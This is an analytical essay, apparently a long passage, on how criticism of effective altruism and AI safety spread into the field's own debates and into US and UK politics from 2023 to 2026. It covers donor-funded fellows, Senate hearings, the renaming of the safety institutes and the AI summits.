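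Political pressure came too late to explain the early cases. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". These attacks came about 18 months after Amodei called the term "effective altruism" outdated, but they give everybody else in the field a reason to follow Amodei's example.

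### The critics' arguments from inside the field

Some safety advocates now attack effective altruism rather than just keeping quiet about it. On 9 September 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay that resembles the outside critics' polemics. Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Gebru and Torres had argued in 2024 that utopian ideologies were driving the race to AGI.

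Outside critics usually say that the ideology makes people exaggerate the danger of extinction, whereas Hendrycks thinks it makes extinction more likely. A reader persuaded by Hendrycks would distrust effective altruists at AI companies but would have no new reason to fund research on biased hiring software.

Nine days later Torres attacked the movement from outside, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a safety publication ran a related criticism, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). It argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to stop the industry, and that humanists should lead instead. Quillette had published a milder criticism in December 2023, in an essay urging the effective altruism movement to reform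 itself by rediscovering humanism.

Both Hendrycks and Williams wrote for AI Frontiers, a site supported by the Center for AI Safety, which announced the site's launch in *AI Safety Newsletter 51*. The site takes submissions from many specialists, so publishing Williams's essay doesn't commit the centre to its argument. But Hendrycks runs the centre, which signed a public attack on Anthropic the day before the essay appeared.

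*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Three and a half years earlier, the centre had published the one-sentence statement on extinction signed by the heads of the leading AI companies.

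| | Statement of May 2023 | Statement of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Human extinction | AI that concentrates power and escapes human control |
| Culprit | Nobody in particular | Anthropic |
| Request | Treat the risk as a global priority | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" |

The newer wording is much closer to that of the outside critics, who had long complained that companies hide behind talk of safety. FTX's collapse is unlikely to explain the difference, since it happened before the first statement came out. But some of the change reflects a change of allies, because in 2023 the centre wanted company heads to sign, and they were unlikely to sign an accusation against themselves.

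The new allies have little in common besides their target. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of MIRI signed the statement alongside Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. So did Guillaume Verdon, who became known online as Beff Jezos for arguing that AI should advance faster. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited Stochastic Parrots, whose authors rejected the letter, so Chowdhury's signature beside Tegmark's suggests that relations have improved between some safety campaigners and some of their old critics. However, the statement leaves out discrimination, labour and data rights, and Verdon's signature shows that people could sign without accepting any theory of what is wrong with AI.

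It's hard to tell whether insiders learned these arguments from outsiders, because they had plenty of chances to reach the same conclusions themselves. In the comments on the 2025 candour post, a forum user called Jason argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest because their funders had money in Anthropic. They might hold back criticism of the company or be harsher on OpenAI. Jason added that outsiders would reasonably discount their policy proposals unless they could show that money had played no part. Jason wrote this well before Torres's essay on the flotation, but after the outside critics of 2023 had raised similar objections to the field's donors.

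The flotation itself probably explains the timing better, because the awkward connection is now to a company worth over a trillion dollars. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company wants to create a race to the top on safety by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. Believing that the company is endangering everyone would be reason enough for Adler and others to doubt this, even if they had never read Gebru.

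### Which public to address

People in the field also disagree about whom they should talk to. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, argues for a mass movement. Safety advocates preferred to deal quietly with researchers, executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. According to Transformer, their silence left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populists. One industry political network had reported raising more than $75 million.

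Many safety advocates had also worried, in a reversal of the distraction argument, that campaigning on jobs, deepfakes or surveillance might push extinction out of legislation altogether. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks the opposite is true, because people who are angry about present harms are the ones who will turn up and put pressure on politicians. The article points out that few people in the field come from the groups AI already harms, such as women targeted with deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi.

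AI-ethics researchers have championed these groups for their own sake for years, while some of Transformer's interviewees do so partly to build support. John Sherman, who runs a group that campaigns on extinction risk, spoke of taking "side roads to get to the destination". A campaigner with Sherman's priorities might lose interest in the moderators' pay if a government agreed to halt work on superintelligence.

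The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He argues that a movement that tries to address everyone's worries may end up dropping existential risk, and that popular policies, such as a ban on new data centres, aren't necessarily good ones. Leicht thinks the field's real assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. That's a serious risk, but the present approach isn't clearly keeping extinction risk on the political agenda either, because messages about it do so badly with the public that legislators have little to gain from championing the issue.

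Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades. Nate Soares has since toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the two met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. According to Transformer, they changed course because they realised they couldn't succeed alone. Their public campaigning answers the complaint that the field is insular, but their message is still that superintelligence will kill everyone, which is the claim outside critics objected to most.

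The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips emerged in which he had told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Altman's home. He had reportedly posted in the online chat of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better option than violence, as the climate movement has. Supporters of Leicht's view could answer that a small, expert field attracts fewer angry people in the first place.

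Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so it helped pay for an article that attributes some of the public's distrust to the field's closeness to effective altruism. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that donors suppress criticism, since the article also calls for a bigger safety movement, which a safety donor may well want.

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who joined effective altruism before its 2017 conference, defended the movement in a personal newsletter on 8 October 2026, while administration officials were attacking it. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) credits effective altruists with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell's recommended charities, and with early support for campaigns to build more housing. Olvera writes that AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes, and that many people join it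 because they care about AI. Most of those Olvera knows work in areas such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, and many would rather avoid the label "AI safety" too.

Olvera is describing friends and colleagues, who may not be typical. The conference papers counted earlier give the claim some support, since most of the recent ones had no known connection to a safety organisation or funder. But funding links the two movements more closely than staff do. Olvera's own evidence that the work is concrete includes Coefficient's list of AI grants.

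Olvera also thinks that many people who say AI will probably kill everyone privately believe the chance is smaller, and "convey certainty to spur action". Outside critics called this fearmongering in 2023. The accusation rests on Olvera's conversations and may be unfair to those who mean what they say. Like Hendrycks's essay, it shows that people in the field now use a critique that once came mostly from outside in their disputes with each other.

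### Paying for journalism

Safety donors also try to influence public debate by funding reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows at news organisations such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, *TIME* and NBC News, and pays their salaries. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (November 2025). The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

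The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found many about the dangers of AI. Its best example is a story by NBC's fellow about claims that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund the centre that pays the fellow. Readers can use that disclosure to judge the story for themselves, but they can't tell from it whether an editor with a different budget would have commissioned the story.

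Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, replied that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors", and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. The centre also says that it selects applicants for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI rather than for their views. This answers the charge of interference, for which the newspaper had little evidence. But it doesn't fully answer the concern about selection, because a donor who pays 16 people to cover AI will get more stories about AI's problems without telling anyone what to write.

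The subjects of those stories complicate the accusation that effective altruists are using journalism to spread fear of extinction. The newspaper's own list includes deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that encourage self-harm. These are mostly the present harms that AI-ethics researchers accused the same donors of ignoring. A conservative newspaper treated them as the donors' favoured cause, which suggests that people outside the dispute no longer see much difference between effective altruists and AI-ethics researchers.

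Testing the charge would require comparing the fellows with other reporters on the same desks. If 60% of the fellows' AI stories concern risks and 55% of their colleagues' do, the money has made little difference to the slant, though it has still paid for more stories. If the colleagues' share is 20%, the centre is either choosing reporters who already worry about AI or making them worry.

### Whether new words change the work

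*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 essay by an effective altruist, describes how changing the way organisations present themselves might unintentionally change their work. According to the essay, people who used to call themselves effective altruists increasingly say they work on AI safety, and university groups are renaming themselves in the same way. Some want to cut ties with the past after FTX, and some are reacting to faster progress in AI. The essay warns that organisations which tone down their beliefs to gain influence could eventually forget them.

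The essay's best example is BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. The most accessible reading on risks in its curriculum covered discrimination, copyright, worker exploitation and privacy before what the essay calls "real risks". The essay's author had met several people who finished the course without seeming to know that anyone worried about extinction. By this account, BlueDot put the critics' subjects first to attract talented students, without accepting the critics' priorities. But the students couldn't know that, and some may go on to work on discrimination because a safety course introduced them to it.

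A reply to the essay explains how the same thing could happen to a whole organisation. The organisation hires people from outside the movement for their expertise and connections, and they shift its culture slightly. The staff who care most about preventing extinction dislike the shift and leave, which makes the next shift easier. After a few rounds, the organisation has the influence it wanted but no longer wants to use it to prevent extinction. Outside critics might be pleased with the result, although they would not have persuaded anyone in the organisation.

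By contrast, 80,000 Hours kept its name but in 2025 adopted a new strategic focus on AI, having previously put more effort into helping people compare causes. Outside critics had complained that the movement steered too many people towards AI, so this change went against their criticism. The essay suggests that the organisation may simply have become more honest, because field-builders had long measured their success largely by how many people they moved into AI.

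One would need dates and a comparison to show that an organisation's new wording changed its work. Suppose two training programmes each send 10% of their graduates into research on bias, and one of them drops "effective altruism" from its name in 2024. By 2026 the renamed programme sends 25% and the other sends 20%. The programme that kept its name rose by 10 percentage points, so the new name can account for at most five points of the other's 15-point rise, if the programmes were otherwise alike. Application forms could then show whether the old name would have put off the extra graduates.

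Coefficient's outside donations grew before it took its new name, so the change in its work led to the change in name. The name could still change the work if it attracts donors who care about AI's effects on workers and pay for research on the subject. To check for this, an outsider would need a complete list of AI grants from before and after November 2025, including the small ones that no fund would feature.

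## Hearings, official letters and government institutes, 2023 to 2025

Safety organisations and their critics both began lobbying governments in earnest in 2023, when few politicians knew much about AI. Transcripts, signed letters and grant records show what officials said and did afterwards. They rarely show where an official first came across an idea, because senators don't cite sources for their questions.

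### Fellows in Congress

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work for the federal government or Congress.

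Bordelon documented the placements well. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million that spring to RAND, a large think tank, and $97 million in two earlier grants to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

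Bordelon relied mostly on critics' opinions for the larger claim that this network pushed Washington to focus on long-term dangers, at the expense of present harms and perhaps to the benefit of OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher, expected the focus on extinction to produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once and waste the chance. Neither pointed to a bill that a fellow had changed. The best example of direct lobbying involved Jeff Alstott of RAND, who wasn't a fellow. In April 2023 he emailed a licensing plan that he said about 40 congressional staff had seen, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final.

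Some offices said their fellows did little work on AI rules. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips. An office would be unlikely to admit that a donor-funded fellow was writing its bills, but Bordelon had no evidence that these accounts were false.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider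 people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also asked for ideological diversity in that document.

Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Raji thought that only a few rich companies could cope with a licensing system. Both could be right, because the rules might not affect a small company until it tried to grow into a large one.

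Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 awarded in January 2022 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including payments to some hosts and other costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and only two to the Senate. The programme was named after Open Philanthropy, which also invited the applications. Levine's account can still be true, since Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants, but outsiders could reasonably see the programme as the funder's own.

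Open Philanthropy's published biographies of the fellows don't suggest that it hired only believers. Three of the 15 had worked at institutes concerned with existential or other long-term risks, including Bostrom's. Another three had worked on AI ethics, and one of them joined a project on equity in government technology. One had also been an organiser with Data for Black Lives, which co-hosted a civil rights briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023. Bordelon presented that briefing as part of the critics' attempt to build a rival network. But the list covers only the first cohort and doesn't include the fellows in Rounds's, Young's and Blumenthal's offices.

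Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) went further, writing in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Bordelon had found many of the fellows on Horizon's website. Their connection to the funder was harder to see, which was Venkatasubramanian's complaint.

Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a different complaint. It focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. The newspaper found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned work on export controls. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape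 the bill. This is weak evidence of influence, because many Republicans want to keep chips from China without any encouragement from effective altruists.

The Examiner also counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that host organisations decide what fellows work on. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

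Neither newspaper could separate a fellow's influence from an office's existing interests. An office that already cares about AI is more likely to want an AI fellow, and its bills would differ from other offices' even without one. A fairer comparison would set offices that received a fellow against offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

### Two Senate hearings

Senators began holding hearings months before Politico's report. On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sceptical of many of the industry's claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the transcript as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

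Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written about privacy, disinformation and bias. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. He then named housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud as harms that were already happening. His list resembles the critics', but his concerns may well have come from his own record rather than from them.

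Blumenthal quoted an earlier remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but still didn't mention extinction. His answers give little support to the idea that he came to distract Congress with talk of the end of humanity.

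Altman asked for a new agency to license the most capable models, with tests such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. This fits the critics' suspicion about licensing better than the one about distraction. Senators asked about elections, children's safety, songwriters' copyright and how well the models worked for people who don't speak English.

No AI-ethics researchers testified. Montgomery, who chaired IBM's ethics board, came closest to their position when she called for rules on particular uses of AI and mandatory bias testing for risky uses. She also opposed regulating the technology itself, a position that favored IBM because it sells AI.

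Ten weeks later, in July, the subcommittee heard from three people who think AI could endanger humanity: Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones such as the misuse of biology, and long-term threats from autonomous models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He spent his opening remarks on biology because he thought AI might help many more people carry out large attacks within two or three years. Russell said that bias, disinformation and effects on employment were already well recognised, offered to discuss them, and turned to the problem of control. Critics had complained that safety researchers mention present harms and move on in this way.

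Although the choice of witnesses favoured extreme risks, the senators kept returning to more immediate problems. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election, Amy Klobuchar asked about criminals who imitate a granddaughter's voice to rob her grandmother, and Marsha Blackburn asked how musicians would make a living.

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, sounded the most like an outside critic. He said the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of a few corporations, and pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly at least 10%. He also entered into the record a *Wall Street Journal* article about the toll on the workers who clean up ChatGPT, a subject Gebru had already been raising. He seems to have reached these views through an older quarrel with technology companies, since he complained that the same firms had escaped regulation over social media.

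Aguirre (2023) responded for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the hearing, in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*. His statement named discrimination and disinformation as current harms that advanced AI could make worse, then turned to existential risk. This may have been a concession to Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors, who had accused the institute of neglecting such harms four months earlier. But these senators plainly cared about present harms, so any competent lobbyist would have mentioned some even without that criticism.

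### Nine closed forums

That autumn Schumer invited experts to nine private AI Insight Forums, and Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests in all. The first forum attracted attention for its billionaires. The trade association CDIA also lists the AI-ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury among the guests, and the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* mentions Raji and the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. Afterwards Schumer spoke of bias, lost jobs and "even the kinds of doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room", according to a transcript from Senate Democrats.

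Later forums covered subjects including work, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and copyright. Only one of the nine forums, on 6 December, was about doomsday scenarios. After the second forum, the digital rights group Access Now still complained that too few civil society organisations were taking part.

Guests at the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "doomsday" risks included Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, a technology specialist from the AFL-CIO and an investor from Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, 2023). Guests told the Washington Examiner that there was a clear divide over how serious the danger was (*'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*). One sceptic, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, urged policymakers in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". An AI ethicist might have said the same, but Omaar's think tank generally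 favours light regulation. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) concluded that unchecked AI poses both immediate and long-term risks.

The forums are good evidence that fear of extinction had not displaced every other concern in the Senate, but they don't show that the critics got their way. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development, a figure someone had proposed at the first forum. They left most of the rule-writing to committees.

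### Politicians who used the distraction argument

A few politicians repeated the critics' case almost word for word. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which Politico published around the end of 2023, reports that Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" at a hearing that October and said they shouldn't take priority over concerns such as equity, bias and privacy. Ted Lieu, another House Democrat, wondered why technology-funded groups so rarely asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the first AI Safety Summit, asked whether the threat isn't existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

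Foushee's wording is so close to the critics' that she probably got the argument from them, directly or indirectly. Their influence on other lawmakers is less clear. Senator Cory Booker also said that people overlooked the AI already sorting their job applications, but he had co-sponsored a bill on biased algorithms in 2019, before the quarrel became prominent. Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race, told Politico it was no surprise that Black lawmakers were at the forefront, because many of AI's present harms fall on Black communities. Politicians who represent those communities can learn about the harms from their constituents.

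The safety side also had successes. Senator Mitt Romney said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI, and Rounds said the thought of biological war kept him up at night. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy defended the concern by noting that people had dismissed the organization's pandemic work as speculative until COVID-19. An anonymous researcher in Washington thought such warnings had limited effect, because frightening stories work for two meetings and policymakers then forget them unless the visitor suggests something they can do.

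### The letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They complained that findings in the safety community "are often self-referential" and lack the improvement that comes from expert criticism (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They added that people in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions.

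Ahmed and colleagues found something very similar in their study of the field, but their paper came out four months later. The members also warned that developing good tests could take years, even without considering how people use AI in different sectors. Lazar and Nelson had made a similar point in *Science* that July. The press release doesn't credit any critics, and members of a science committee could have reached either point on their own.

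They also had an ordinary procedural complaint. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, also from Politico, NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they planned to fund two outside groups without apparent competition. They didn't mention the plan at a public session two weeks later or when they briefed congressional staff in December. Two anonymous sources said one of the groups was RAND. The letter didn't name RAND as a recipient, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that hadn't gone through academic peer review.

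An oversight committee would probably object to grants awarded without competition, whoever received them. Politico's sources said that Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND made the concern worse, and Chowdhury took the letter as a sign that Congress was noticing the ideology behind some scientific-sounding claims. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not decided anything. If the committee's account of the November meeting is right, NIST reconsidered because of the letter. But the committee's members had much more power over NIST than any critic did, because they oversaw its work.

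In February 2024, three of the six signed another letter, this one asking for an extra $10 million for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lieu also signed. Apparently they wanted better safety research rather than less of it. That April, the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, the institute's head of AI safety, so NIST wasn't avoiding the movement either.

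The two letters also show that tracing influence through fellows can be misleading. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that four senators had asked for the same sum in January: Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Maria Cantwell. The first three had Horizon fellows, and Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, which had hired its fellow full-time. But the House Science Committee also had a Horizon fellow, and its leaders had just written harshly about safety research.

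### The House of Lords and Senator Cruz

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models in February 2024. It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely within ten. It advised the government to keep monitoring these risks without being distracted from AI's opportunities and its more limited, immediate risks. The committee also thought the government had become too attached to a narrow view of AI safety, and asked for safeguards against groupthink and companies gaining too much influence over their regulators.

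The peers had therefore adopted the distraction argument and part of the critique of the field's insularity. They had taken evidence from dozens of witnesses on both sides, so they probably didn't arrive at these views independently. But they differed from the critics on where attention should go instead. They supported copyright holders, as many critics did, and worried about fraud and cyberattacks, but they also wanted Britain to compete harder in AI. That would have disappointed anyone who thinks companies should stop building general-purpose models.

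Senator Ted Cruz moved further from the critics' aims. In November 2024, shortly before he became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that began inside Bostrom's institute and received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Cruz asked whether its work on American policy had required it to register as a foreign agent.

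Like the critics Bordelon quoted, Cruz objected to a well-funded network having too much influence over AI rules. But he thought the result would be too much regulation, along European lines, while they thought it would be the wrong kind. He did not need Raji's arguments, since American politicians have long used the law on foreign agents against groups they distrust. If he had driven the Centre out of Washington, that would not have brought a law against biased hiring software any closer.

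### What the safety institutes dropped

By the end of 2023, some researchers were uncomfortable with the word "safety". Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of whole systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he no longer wanted to be known for "AI safety" because effective altruists had made it "a tainted word". In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word from the names of their AI safety institutes.

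The first change came in Britain, whose AI Safety Institute had begun in November 2023 with a plan to study AI's effects on society as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chairman, said its focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, the new name changed the institute's work less than the announcement implied. Even so, a government had publicly excluded bias, the subject AI-ethics researchers write about most. The institute continued its work on loss of control, and the Alignment Project soon began to fund more of it.

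In March 2025, *WIRED* reported that NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from the American institute's research partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. In its July AI plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

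The change removed terms used by both AI safety and AI ethics, but it excluded more of the subject matter of AI ethics. Under the new name, safety researchers could still test whether a model can help make a bioweapon, but researchers testing whether it treats Black job applicants fairly could not expect the same support.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" might have pleased critics who were tired of speculation, and in that narrow sense the institutes moved towards them. In terms of Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions, the new remits favour current systems and measurable harms, but those harms are still extreme. Discrimination is at least as demonstrable as an AI-assisted chemical attack, so the demand for evidence doesn't explain why the remits omit it.

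A change of government explains the American decisions much better than the critics' influence does, since the critics had asked for close to the opposite. Britain had kept the same government since July 2024, but it wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. Critics may have helped unintentionally by arguing for years that "safety" was a cover for somebody's ideology, a suspicion that officials who disliked regulation could use. But no official document from either renaming credits the critics, and the American administration had its own objections to the word.

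### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The international summits also dropped "safety" from their titles, but they moved in a different direction from the institutes.

| Date | Place | Title | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Misuse, loss of control and other risks from the most capable models |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
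| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |

On paper, the Paris summit was a gain for the ethics critics. Its agenda included work as a separate theme and the environmental harm caused by AI, and its final declaration called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led with the backing of 30 countries and published just before the summit, covered bias, lost jobs, copyright and environmental damage as well as loss of control. This range of topics was much closer to the broad definition of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend than the Bletchley agenda had been.

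But the declaration wasn't binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Three days after the summit closed, Britain announced that its institute wouldn't focus on bias. The Paris summit also promoted building AI at least as much as restraining it. France used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, mostly from private sources, which would pay for the sort of data centres that environmental critics object to.

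The host government chooses a summit's title and most of its programme, which is a simpler explanation for the changes than a victory by either group of researchers. Britain wanted to lead the world on safety, France had an AI industry to promote, and India wanted poorer countries to have more access to the technology. India's aim overlaps with the critics' complaint that a few rich companies control AI. But a government that wants hundreds of millions more people to use AI has little reason to adopt the rest of the critics' agenda, especially the call not to build general-purpose systems at all.

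## US officials against effective altruism, 2025 and 2026

In his 2024 letter, Senator Cruz had complained about a single research group. By September 2026, the defence secretary, the Pentagon's head of research and one of President Trump's most influential advisers on AI had all attacked effective altruism by name. Much of their criticism resembled Gebru's warnings, which she had been making since 2022, about the movement's ideology and its billionaires. But she wanted governments to restrain AI companies, while these officials wanted most of the companies to build faster.

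### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a pause. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

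The total is believable because Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account, is known to have given more than half of it. Its spokesperson defended the spending without disputing its size, replying that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks".

It's much less clear that the money changed public opinion. Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways that could explain the gap, so a comparison with other rich democracies would have told him more. Warnings about extinction also do badly when researchers test them on the public, and Americans mention lost jobs far more often than uncontrollable AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Eva Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and unemployment,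 which aren't what the billionaires talk about. The donors pay for some reporting on present harms, which may have added slightly to these fears but can hardly explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

*In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, an earlier LessWrong post, complained that Sacks talked about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" all the time. According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), he also suggested that companies such as Anthropic stress safety to get rules that will hurt their competitors. Critics of AI safety had made much the same accusation in 2023, when OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing system.

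Conservatives who wanted regulation soon faced the donor argument too. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, was a leading figure in Humans First, which had published a letter calling for careful rules on AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the possibility that Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement launched by effective altruists. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that careful rules are a bad idea.

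### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took up the subject during a contract dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026 he promised that military AI "will not be woke", and in late February he gave the company until that Friday to accept the military's terms or lose $200 million (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it would support every lawful use of its models for national security except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

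On 27 February, after talks had stalled, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to strong-arm the military, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also called the company's philosophy "defective altruism". The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his words. Forlini quotes them alongside the official statements from September, which makes the September campaign look slightly larger than it was.

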